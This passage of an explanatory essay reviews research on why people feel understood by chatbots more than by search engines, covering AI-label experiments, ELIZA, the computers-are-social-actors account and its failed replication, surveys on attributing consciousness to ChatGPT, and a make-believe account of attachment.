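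None of these partners could understand, validate or care about anything the participants wrote, yet closeness rose by about a point on average. Trading confidences can therefore create some closeness even without any response to what the other person has revealed. The diaries support this, since a partner's disclosures predicted closeness even after Laurenceau and colleagues controlled for responsiveness. The participants may also have imagined a response, because an answer that arrives after a pause looks as if it came from someone who had just read theirs.

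An honest chatbot mostly can't build closeness this way. It has no treasured memory to share after the runner describes her divorce, so it has to rely on responding well. The experiment had no group that answered the eight questions without getting answers back, so it can't show how much of the rise came from reading the partner's answers and how much from writing about one's own life for 15 minutes.

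### What an AI label takes away

In the second part of the experiment, everyone did the deep-talk version, and Kleinert and colleagues told some participants that their partner was an AI. This was true for half of those participants and false for the rest. People who believed their partner was an AI felt less close afterward (3.72) than those who believed their partner was human (4.17), regardless of whether an AI or a human had written the answers. They also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198.

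The paper's title adds that AI did better than humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this claim, since closeness under the AI label, calculated from the published figures, was about 3.7 for both human and AI writing. But the statistical test of whether the AI's lead depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the AI label lowered closeness in general than that it cancelled an advantage of the AI's writing.

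The AI label also seems to have lowered people's initial closeness to their partner more than it limited how much closer they grew. Closeness rose by about 1.0 point during the questions under the AI label and by about 1.2 points under the human one. The final gap was 0.45, so more than half of it must have existed before the first deep question, when participants had exchanged little more than names, ages, homes and subjects of study.

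*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found a similar pattern with replies that did respond to the participant. People described a complex situation they were facing, then read a reply labeled, sometimes falsely, as written by a human or an AI. They felt more heard, better understood and more connected when an AI had written the reply, but these feelings were weaker when they thought it came from an AI. The AI's replies gave emotional support and mostly avoided practical suggestions. This may help people feel heard, but it would be less welcome to someone who wants advice, such as a runner deciding whether to rest.

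With accurate labels, these two effects roughly cancelled out. People felt as heard by an AI they knew to be an AI as by a human they knew to be human, as Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

Other researchers have found the same effect. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* describes a series of experiments with more than 6,000 people, who rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a human had written them, although an AI wrote every reply. The title overstates the finding, because people can rate a reply as less empathetic and still find it comforting.

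The effect of an AI label is usually small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic when its label named a human author rather than an AI. The gap in closeness that Kleinert and colleagues found is about the same size (0.24). In the medical advice study, the label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand, so they weren't simply rating AI advice lower on everything. Advice credited to a human working with AI was rated no more empathetic than advice credited to AI alone. Some readers may value a person's attention and take any help from AI as a sign that they received less of it.

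The same words lose some of their effect when people attribute them to a machine, so belief about the source matters. But they lose only some of it, so much of the effect must come from the words themselves. Belief about the source doesn't explain why a chatbot feels different from a search engine, because label experiments compare a supposed human with a supposed machine, and people who use ChatGPT or Google know that both are machines. If feeling understood required belief in a human author, search would have the advantage, because people wrote most of the pages it lists, though none of them were replying to the person searching.

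### Feeling connected to a known machine

Hiding the fact that the partner was an AI can't fully explain why people in these experiments felt close to it. Among the participants whom Kleinert and colleagues told that they had an AI partner, closeness still rose by about a point. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which talking about emotions for 25 minutes helped people whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human.

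In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues told all participants that they were chatting with AI. In the last of three experiments, 100 people each talked with one chatbot that imitated their own personality and another that imitated its opposite. They rated statements such as "I felt that they understood me" and "I felt distant from them", and felt more affiliation with the chatbot that resembled them. Participants knew both chatbots were AI, so that knowledge can't explain the difference. However, in all three experiments the stated aim was to find out whether participants would get along with the AI if it were a real person. This invites people to treat it as a character, which ordinary users may not do.

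Many people avoid sympathy from AI when they can choose. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had participants imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. Participants then picked a reply from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI", and the labels were always true. Across four studies, people chose human replies more often but rated the AI replies they chose as better at making them feel heard.

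People rated only the replies they had chosen, so those who liked AI contributed more of the ratings of AI replies. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies, and those replies may have been easy to beat. But the third study used human replies that other people had rated highly or that trained crisis responders had written, and the fourth used participants' own experiences. Wenger and colleagues found the same pattern in every study.

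Low expectations may be part of the reason. In the last three studies by Raveendhran and Foulk, people expected less empathy from AI than from humans, and AI exceeded their expectations by more than humans did, which made its support seem more effective. A perceptive remark that the runner would expect from a friend may be a pleasant surprise from a chatbot. If so, some of the effect could fade as people come to expect sympathy from software, as Raveendhran and Foulk also suggest. Low expectations don't help search engines in this way, because a list of links shows no empathy and so can't exceed them.

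Knowing that they are talking to a machine seems to have mixed effects on how much people reveal. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". They disclosed more to Sam. The sample was small and the topics, such as work and social life, were fairly neutral, so the result is weak evidence about confessions. People may write more to a person out of politeness but still prefer to tell a machine about something they are ashamed of.

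None of these experiments included ordinary search. A fair comparison would have people type the same worry and then read the same sympathetic paragraph, either as an extract from a web page or as a chatbot's reply, with its true source stated each time. Since the words would be the same, if the chatbot's reply made people feel more understood, it would have to be because it seemed meant for them. A third group could read a paragraph that mentions details of their own worry, which no existing web page could do.

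### How earlier confessions affect later replies

In a long conversation, a user's disclosure can keep affecting the chatbot's replies after the subject has changed. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, studied this by using a language model to simulate users who revealed things at four depths, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. They sent the same message after different earlier conversations to see how the history affected the reply.

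One study compared four models on 26 kinds of behaviour, as judged by other language models, and found significant differences in 119 of 832 comparisons (about 14%). Conversation history had the clearest effect on whether the model accepted the user's account of a situation. One user wrote about focusing on work and climbing. The model praised this as a smart way to manage energy after one conversation, but treated it as a shield against deeper feelings after another in which the user had been vulnerable from the start.

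Time spent on deep disclosure seemed to matter more than the most personal thing the user revealed, though Kwok and colleagues couldn't fully separate depth from duration. The effect also continued after the disclosure ended. After four turns of ordinary talk, 30 of 38 initial differences were still detectable, at a little over half their original size. One simulated user mentioned panic attacks while working on a project, then moved on to schedules and requirements. When the user later needed to find the project's marking guide, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included advice on what to do if looking for it set off another attack.

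All eight models in this comparison offered more empathy and validation than human supporters did in a collection of real support conversations, and they adjusted their validation differently when users moved back to lighter subjects. One human supporter reassured a person who was anxious about failing a test, then just asked for the score once the conversation became more practical. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, responded to a user's tight budget for building a loft with practical encouragement before the user made an emotional confession, and with emotional reassurance afterward.

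Kwok and colleagues studied no human users, so their results describe what models write, not how it feels to read it. Users might disagree about whether they like the reminder about panic attacks, as they did about the flossing chatbot's memory. In the knee conversation, the chatbot could mention the divorce again when the runner asks which shoes to buy. A friend would probably remember the divorce too, but would know not to bring it up when answering a question about shoes.

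## Social habits applied to computers

People have also reacted socially to much simpler software than these models. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It had no information about the world and kept almost no record of what the user had typed, so people who felt that it understood them must have read most of that understanding into its replies.

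### How ELIZA produced a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample conversation in which the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program replies, "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The program produced this reply by reading the sentence from left to right and looking up each word in a small dictionary of keywords. It found no keyword before the comma, so it deleted "Well". Then it found "my", and changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you".

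Other keywords came with templates. A template for sentences containing "you" and, later, "me" could split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule dropped the first part and put the third between "What makes you think I" and "you", producing "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have handled any other verb the same way, including an invented one.

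When a sentence contained several keywords, the program used the one with the highest rank. In Weizenbaum's example, "I know everybody laughed at me", it used "everybody" rather than "I". Weizenbaum had ranked "everybody" higher before the conversation began because people who talk about everybody often have a particular person in mind, and the program could then ask who that was.

Near the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend, whom the user mentioned much earlier. The program probably asked this because it found no keyword in the user's message. In that case, it could either print an empty remark or bring back something it had made from an earlier sentence. The question looks like the most perceptive remark in the exchange and counts as interactive on Rafaeli's scale of contingency, although the program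 had no grounds for connecting bullies with the boyfriend.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the recovered original code, run with the published rules, reproduced the article's conversation except in two places, so the conversation was not invented for the article.

Another of Weizenbaum's rules could have turned a runner's "I am worried about my knee" into "How long have you been worried about your knee", which a physiotherapist might well ask. But typing "Should I stop running?" would have deleted the question, because MIT's system used the question mark as the command for deleting a line.

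Weizenbaum gave the program the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without looking ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. According to Weizenbaum, this assumption helps speakers keep their "sense of being heard and understood", which they reinforce by crediting their partner with knowledge and insight. He pointed out that this sense can be an illusion between people too.

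### What Weizenbaum reported about users

The 1966 article contains very little about how people reacted to ELIZA. According to its main passage on the subject, quoted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. The passage doesn't include the number of subjects or what they had been told beforehand. They were typing on a remote typewriter, through which another person could have answered, so the mistake was less strange than it would be now.

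Weizenbaum's secretary famously, and supposedly, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. The story comes from Weizenbaum, not from her, and in another version she was outraged to learn that he could read the logs. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether she felt that she was confiding in somebody or just didn't want her boss reading over her shoulder, as people don't want others reading their diaries. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" after brief use of the program, but this was his judgement, not a measurement.

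Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret machines. One experiment he proposed, but never ran, was to tell people that they were communicating with a machine and find out what they came to believe about it. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study communication, but not this question specifically. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was interested in how such programs gave people the feeling of an authentic conversation, but he never published the work. The most famous evidence that people respond socially to a chatbot is therefore a sentence in an article and a few anecdotes. Careful experiments came about 30 years later, mostly with computers that couldn't hold a conversation.

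### The computers-are-social-actors account

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, ran many of those experiments with colleagues in the 1990s. Their explanation is the computers-are-social-actors account, or CASA, which makes four claims:

1. People have practised the rules of social life so often that they follow them without deciding to.
2. Certain cues, such as words that respond to what a person has done, set these rules going.
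3. People then attend to the cues and not to the fact that the source is a machine.
4. They therefore respond socially, and sincerely deny it when someone asks.

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) illustrates the third claim with a story about the ventriloquist Shari Lewis, who took her puppet Lamb Chop to a US congressional hearing. After the puppet gave its view on television violence, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. The senator presumably knew how puppets work, but for a moment didn't act on that knowledge.

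Reeves and Nass argue that people can respond socially to a computer without believing it has feelings. They call anthropomorphism rare and say it isn't the basis of these responses. In their view, people can treat a computer purely as a tool, but this takes effort and is harder when people are tired or distracted.

Reeves and Nass trace these social reactions to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a separate way of reacting to machines that behave socially. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, rely instead on the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness, in which a familiar situation triggers old habits and categories and the person overlooks whatever is new. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because evolved reactions should hardly change in a few decades, while people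 can unlearn or replace a habit.

### Three cues in search and in chat

Nass and Moon name three features of computers that are likely to trigger social habits: they produce words, their responses depend on a series of earlier inputs, and they fill roles that people usually fill. ELIZA had all three in a primitive form.

| Cue | Ordinary search | ELIZA | Current chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words as output** | Partly: titles and extracts that other people wrote | Yes, though often the user's own words turned around | Yes, new sentences addressed to the user |
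| **Replies based on earlier inputs** | Weakly: each list depends mainly on the latest query | Mostly the latest sentence, with an occasional return to an earlier one | Strongly: the model receives the conversation so far |
| **A role people usually fill** | Faintly: a librarian who points to sources | A psychotherapist | An adviser, tutor or coach, depending on the question |

The chatbot clearly scores higher than search on all three, so the account predicts the difference people report feeling. But search has some of each. It puts words on the screen in response to the runner's request, and finding the right page on knee pain was once a librarian's job.

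Reeves and Nass insist that people need very little encouragement to treat computers socially. People in their studies responded socially to plain black-and-white text, and adding a human voice made no difference. If so little is enough, search engines should also trigger social habits, and the account has to explain why using one feels like operating a tool. It would need a threshold for when cues trigger a social response, or a rule for how responses grow as cues get stronger, and researchers haven't agreed on either. The account therefore better explains why someone might treat a chatbot socially than why the same person doesn't treat a search engine that way.

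### Politeness to a computer

The best-known test of the account uses a rule of politeness. People usually give a kinder opinion of a performance when the performer asks for it than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass describe bringing 22 people, all with a lot of computer experience, into a laboratory to see whether they would follow this rule with a computer.

The computer presented 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and asked how much each participant already knew about the subject. It claimed to choose further facts based on the answers, but everyone saw the same ones. It then gave a test, marked it and praised its own teaching. Finally, participants rated the computer on 22 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Half the participants typed their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and the other half used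 an identical one across the room.

People who rated a computer on that same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives than people who used a second computer, and their answers varied less. When the researchers replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, the ratings on paper were also lower and more varied. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two experiments with 30 people each, one using text and the other using voices. Both compared all three ways of giving the ratings and found the same pattern. When Reeves and Nass explained their prediction afterwards, every participant said they had not changed a rating out of politeness to a computer and were never likely to.

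Reeves and Nass argue that the participants were not simply being polite to the programmer. They say that nobody reported thinking about a programmer, and that people who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. Someone who wanted to spare that person's feelings would have had equal reason to be kind on either machine.

The Dish's *Following Our Programming* (2013) describes an experiment on returning favours in which participants used a computer to search for information and got either good or bad results. The computer then asked for help in matching a colour palette to human perception. People spent much more time helping if its search results had been useful. American participants also did more for the computer that had helped them than for a different one that asked the same favour, so mood alone, such as annoyance at bad results, wouldn't explain the effect.

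The experiment suggests that people can apply a social rule even to a machine that finds information for them. However, this machine also asked for a favour in words, which ordinary search engines don't do. The request may have led participants to treat the machine as something they owed a favour in return for its help.

Nass and others found similar results for other social rules. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated helpers, reports that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer labelled as part of their own colour team. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) tested whether people prefer a computer that resembles them. In the study, 48 people used computers that had been given dominant or submissive "personalities" with a minimal set of cues. The range of rules is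 one of the account's strengths, but much of the evidence comes from one research group and small samples.

### A replication with no difference

Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, mostly women in their early twenties, following the original scripts closely (*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, 2023). The computer again presented 20 facts, gave a test, told everyone they had got eight of 12 questions right, always the same eight, and praised itself. It called itself "this computer" and never used "I". Then 74 people rated the computer on the same machine and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

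| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Average rating, original experiment** | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| **Average rating, 2022 replication** | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| **Spread of ratings, original experiment** | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| **Spread of ratings, 2022 replication** | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Heyselaar suggests that the effect depends on novelty. People in the early 1990s used computers mainly for typing and email, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them, whereas students in 2022 had grown up with software that talks. If this is right, the evolutionary explanation is weaker, since brains haven't changed in 30 years. Social reactions to chatbots might also fade within a generation.

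The replication measured the effect much better than the original did. The original had about ten people per group, so its comparison could reach statistical significance only if the groups differed by nearly a full standard deviation. The difference it found, about 1.6 standard deviations, was probably an overestimate even if the effect was real. The replication is compatible with a true difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, so it doesn't rule out a small politeness effect.

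Heyselaar's experiment is weaker evidence for the novelty explanation, because it tested one old technology and didn't vary how familiar it was. Heyselaar supports the explanation by sorting earlier experiments by how familiar the technology was. Experiments with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016 found an effect, while those with a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 did not. But people in 2003 may not have been used to chatbots, and Heyselaar sorted the experiments after their results were known. Dutch students may also differ from Californian ones in how kindly they rate things.

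Heyselaar also mentions that people may now assume all computers are connected, in which case they would be polite on both machines because the second offers no privacy. The averages fit this surprisingly well, since both 5.7s are close to the original polite score and far from the frank one. But comparing averages across 30 years and two countries is risky, and a better computer screen alone might have raised the newer ones.

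*The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* (2025) adds to this doubt. In its experiment, being able to tell agents apart by colour made no significant difference to people's trust or empathy. The paper suggests that people may carry over their reaction from one agent to others that look like it. If they do this with computers, a second, identical machine isn't a neutral party to complain to, and the test can't distinguish people who are polite to both machines from people who are polite to neither.

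### Stronger cues and newer machines

In reply to Heyselaar, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at sending social cues, so the account should apply to language models. This is reasonable, since nothing in the tutoring program resembled a reply to the runner's fear of missing the race. But no one seems to have published a rerun of the politeness test with a language model yet, so the evidence comes from other social rules.

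Some research shows people judging chatbots by familiar social standards. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, participants evaluated polite or direct feedback from either a chatbot or a teacher. Polite wording made the source seem more benevolent, but participants rated the chatbot as less benevolent than the teacher overall. They apparently applied the same standard of politeness to both while still taking into account whether the source was a machine.

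People treat machines less generously than other people when money or a choice is at stake. In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues' *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), 3,552 people played two-player economic games, and fairness, trust and cooperation all fell when a language model was involved. *One size fits all?* (2026) used a task that measures whether people leave another party a choice. Participants didn't extend this courtesy to a robot as they do to humans, even after the researchers adjusted the task's context and materials.

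There is some evidence that social reactions fade with use. Heyselaar cites an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot for three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy and likability with each conversation. In the survey by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, daily users of ChatGPT found it more human-like than lighter users did, though they had chosen how often to use it. The three-week experiment used a weaker system, which may have run out of things to say. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that research in this tradition mostly studied single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing. Familiarity may make such a computer boring, but a chatbot that remembers its user can become more personal over time.

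*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises a revision of the account, in which people who deal with machines often enough learn scripts specific to machines and follow them instead of human ones, just as automatically. A script is a learned sequence of behaviour for a familiar kind of encounter.

This could explain why search feels less social. People have had more than 25 years to learn what to do with a search box: type a few keywords, scan the list, click, go back. Conversational software was unfamiliar to most people until recently, so they may have used the closest script they had, the one for talking to a person. The runner who went from "knee pain after running" to "Should I stop running?" would then have switched scripts. If so, the social feeling should weaken as people develop habits specific to chatbots, such as pasting in a document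 with no greeting. It should also be weaker in people who learned to use chatbots at the same age as they learned to search.

### Whether the response is mindless

Reeves and Nass concluded from the participants' denials that the politeness was "unconscious and automatic", which is a stronger conclusion than the denials support. Each participant rated the computer in only one place, so they couldn't know what rating they would have given in the other. They could honestly deny having changed anything, whatever had caused the difference between the groups.

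The cause may not have been social. People who stayed at the same computer gave their ratings on the screen that had just announced how well it had performed, which could have made their ratings higher and more alike. Those who used another computer or pencil and paper answered away from that screen. Politeness would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A version in which the computer says nothing about its own performance would help, because people who stayed at the same screen would have no praise to copy.

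Reeves and Nass also rely on self-reports to dismiss the possibility that participants were knowingly pretending the computer was a person, since none said they were. But elsewhere in the book they argue that people are poor judges of their own reactions to media. If so, participants' failure to mention pretending is weak evidence that they weren't.

Experiments with labels show that people's beliefs about the source affect how they converse. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), participants typed to a computer that gave scripted replies, but some believed a person in the next room was answering. Those participants did much more to build a relationship through the conversation. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they took for human. Kleinert and colleagues' finding that people felt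 less close to a partner labeled as AI fits the same pattern. Defenders of the social-habits account can answer that the label itself reminds people of the source, and that social habits should weaken when this happens. In everyday use, nobody interrupts the conversation to remind people that the chatbot is a program.

A more direct test is to distract people. If treating a machine as a tool takes effort, people should treat it more socially when they are busy with something else. The communication researcher E.-J. Lee tested this in 2010 with a computer that flattered its users. Users liked it more than a computer that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. This suggests that doubting the machine takes attention, which supports part of the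 account. But undistracted people also liked the flattery, so enjoying it didn't depend on distraction.

The same method would work with a chatbot and a search engine. Participants could get help with a knee problem from one or the other, then rate it either in the same window or on a neutral form from the university. Half of them would have to remember an eight-digit number throughout. To address the worry about connected computers, the researchers would have to convince everyone that the company would never see the ratings on the form. If mindless social habits explain why chatbots feel different, people should rate the chatbot more kindly in its own window than on the form, the gap should be larger among those remembering the number, and the search engine should show little or no gap.

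## Attributing a mind, or playing along with a character

A runner who types "thanks" to a chatbot after asking about their knee may be following a habit learned from dealing with people. Or the runner may suspect that the chatbot is thinking about the knee, or may be sure that it isn't and play along anyway, as people do with a character in a novel. These explanations differ in what the user takes the chatbot to be, but each can lead the user to type the same word.

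### Three reasons to see something human

People anthropomorphise some things much more than others. Someone may plead with a car on a cold morning but never talk to a toaster. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, explain such differences by three factors. The first is people's extensive knowledge of other people, which they apply to nonhuman things when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to explain and predict what something will do. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for social contact.

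Knowledge about people is easy to apply to a chatbot, because until recently almost anything that answered a question in full sentences was a person. Reinecke argues in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* that people take communication itself as a sign of an agent, and cites research in which even babies too young to speak do so. Movement alone can also make something seem like an agent. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a short film of moving shapes, and all but one described the shapes as if they were alive, for instance as fighting or chasing each other.

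A results page also contains plenty of text, but the runner knows that a clinic or a forum user wrote it. The runner therefore uses knowledge about people to picture those writers, and applies little of it to the search engine.

The wish to predict matters most when something behaves unexpectedly. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it does what the driver wants but may seem to have a mind of its own once it starts lurching and stalling. A search engine also mostly does what its user wants. By the same reasoning, it should seem most like a mind when it goes wrong, for example when it returns pages about arthritis however the runner words the query.

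A chatbot is harder to predict, since the same question can produce different answers. Thinking of it as an adviser who wants to help gives the runner a good idea of what it will write next. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes this usefulness as a straightforward argument for attributing beliefs and goals to language models. It is a weak argument that the models really have beliefs or goals, but a good reason for users to keep thinking of them this way.

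A chatbot can reply to someone who wants social contact, while a search engine can at best help that person find other people. Wanting contact should therefore make a chatbot seem more human but have little effect on how human a search engine seems.

The three-factor theory explains responses to search better than the social-habits account does, because it allows for differences of degree. Search scores low on all three factors, so the theory predicts that people will occasionally see a little humanity in it. But the theory is hard to refute. If a chatbot seemed less human after months of use, the theory could explain this by saying that the user had learned to predict it, and if it seemed more human, by saying that it had come to fit what the user knows about people. To test the theory, researchers would have to change one factor at a time, for example by telling half the users beforehand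 how the chatbot will respond to each kind of question. If the wish to predict the chatbot matters, those users should see less of a mind in it.

### Thinking and feeling

Seeing a mind in something can mean crediting it with agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, or with experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain or joy. The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found these two dimensions in 2007, when they asked people to compare the mental capacities of characters such as a baby, a robot and God. People credited the baby with much experience and little agency, God with much agency and little experience, and the robot with some agency and hardly any experience.

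A runner could believe that a chatbot plans a training schedule without believing that it worries about the runner's knee. The chatbot's "halve your weekly distance" can be good advice whether or not it can feel anything, but its "that must be frustrating" would be sincere only if it could feel.

*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) connects these dimensions with two of the factors. People think about their enemies' plans to anticipate what they will do, and about their friends' feelings to be close to them. If this carries over to software, a runner trying to work out why the chatbot changed its advice would be more likely to attribute agency to it, and a runner looking for comfort after a divorce would be more likely to attribute experience.

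### Surveys of whether ChatGPT is conscious

The best-known figure on such beliefs, that 67% of Americans attribute some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, comes from a 2024 paper by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. They surveyed a stratified sample of 300 people in the US, according to the University of Waterloo. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated it from 1 (clearly doesn't have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does). The 67% includes everyone who chose a number above 1.

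"Some degree" therefore includes a person who answered 2, who might have meant that ChatGPT is very dimly conscious or that it almost certainly isn't conscious. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes the scale as a measure of confidence, which supports the second interpretation and undermines the headline. Colombatto has said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality." The survey supports the weaker claim that two-thirds of the respondents would not rule it out.

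A later experiment shows more clearly how the answers were spread. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans the same question in July and August 2024. This time 43% chose 1, up from 33%. The average was 21.5, but the median was 6. Going by the published figures, those who chose a number above 1 averaged about 37, still nearer to "clearly does not" than to "clearly has".

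The participants also rated 20 capacities. The ten that concerned intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, averaged 59, and the ten that concerned experience, such as fear and happiness, averaged 12. This is much like the pattern for the robot in 2007. Most people seem to believe that ChatGPT thinks to a fair extent and feels very little.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the ten-country study, in which 75% of people rated a chatbot as conscious. Colombatto and colleagues asked specifically about conscious experiences and labelled the ends of the scale, so their figures probably better reflect what people believe. But the figures are old, and today's chatbots may make a different impression.

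In the 2024 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. Colombatto took this as a sign that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something has a mind, but the survey involved no conversation. People who see a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy using it more, and so use it more often. The rise in the share answering 1 also fits poorly with Colombatto's interpretation, because the second group answered 13 months after the first, while use of ChatGPT was growing. The extra task in the later experiment is unlikely to explain the rise, since participants who gave their ratings before the task rated ChatGPT as even less conscious than the others did. The rise may just reflect differences between the two samples.

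In the extra task, participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. When the two answers conflicted, they switched 58% of the time. People who considered ChatGPT more conscious were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything slightly less likely (a correlation of -0.10). People who considered it more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice. Yet those who considered it more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Thinking that a chatbot has feelings may go with a warm opinion of it, but doesn't seem to be why people follow its advice.

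### Reading a few replies

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone ran four experiments with ChatGPT, Llama and Claude to test whether contact with a chatbot changes these ratings. One of the researchers describes them in *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026). Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, and others talked with one themselves. Afterwards, people attributed more agency to the chatbot and, in some cases, more experience. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research in which three answers were enough to raise the ratings.

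Reading selected examples sometimes had a larger effect than having a conversation. The researchers think this is because many people who got a live chatbot asked it plain factual questions, as they would a search engine, while the examples showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. If they are right, a chat window alone does little to suggest a mind, and people who use a chatbot like a search engine will tend to see it that way. The researchers could test this by having new participants read transcripts of those factual conversations. If the content explains the difference, reading them should have as little effect as taking part did.

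The result also separates attributing a mind from feeling that one has company. A reader of Einstein's letters can recognize his intelligence without feeling that he is in the room. Similarly, someone reading a chatbot's reply to another person can conclude that the chatbot is clever without feeling they have company, because nothing in the reply depends on what they have said.

Some wording seems to suggest consciousness more than other wording does. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises a survey on chatbot dialogue in which the chatbot's reflections on its own thinking and expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such wording and adds references to a personal past. The search results on knee pain may contain far more knowledge than the chatbot's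 reply, but they don't include expressions of doubt about their ranking. The same wording made some respondents see more consciousness and others less. One reader may take "I might be wrong" as honest reflection and another as a stock phrase that a company put there.

### The make-believe account

People can also respond to feelings they don't believe in. They cry over characters in films, and nobody thinks they have made a mistake about who exists. On the make-believe account, users respond to a chatbot in the same way, with real feelings and no belief that a person is there. The philosopher Tom Roberts defends this view in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds*, published in the journal Philosophical Studies in 2026. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* includes the paper's abstract. The argument has roughly five steps:

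1. Chatbots quickly produce fluent text that fits the context, which gives a realistic impression of an intelligent speaker.
2. That impression is poor evidence of a mind, because emotion, perception and action seem to be bound up with having a living body.
3. People are used to imagining the thoughts and feelings of characters in books and films, and respond to them emotionally.
4. When they talk with a chatbot, they often do the same and imagine a speaker with thoughts and experiences.
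5. They can therefore be fond of the chatbot and still see nothing wrong with wiping its memory or switching it off, because they know that little is at stake morally.

The second step is about chatbots and the others are mostly about users, so the psychological explanation could be correct without it. A user who is sure that chatbots have no minds, but imagines that one does, is making believe even if chatbots turn out to have minds. Someone convinced that a chatbot loves them isn't pretending, even if the chatbot feels nothing.

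Much of the argument depends on the last two steps. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* calls the paper a study and reports that people have "few qualms" about rebooting these systems or wiping their memory. But the paper is a philosophical argument, and Roberts did not measure how users feel about doing this. The observation is plausible for most people. But people also clear calculators without guilt, so a lack of guilt supports the account only in users who are also fond of the chatbot. Even then, a user might believe that the chatbot has feelings but that a reset doesn't hurt it.

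If people are engaging in make-believe with chatbots, search feels different because a results page gives the runner no character to imagine, only links to pages by real people. A chatbot's reply has a speaker, although in the knee conversation it is just a helpful adviser with no name or history. Roberts notes that people don't worry about chatbots being bored or lonely between conversations. Viewers of a long-running television series often do wonder what its characters are doing between episodes, so if a chatbot is a fictional character, it must be a minor one for most users.

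### Attached users who deny that anyone is there

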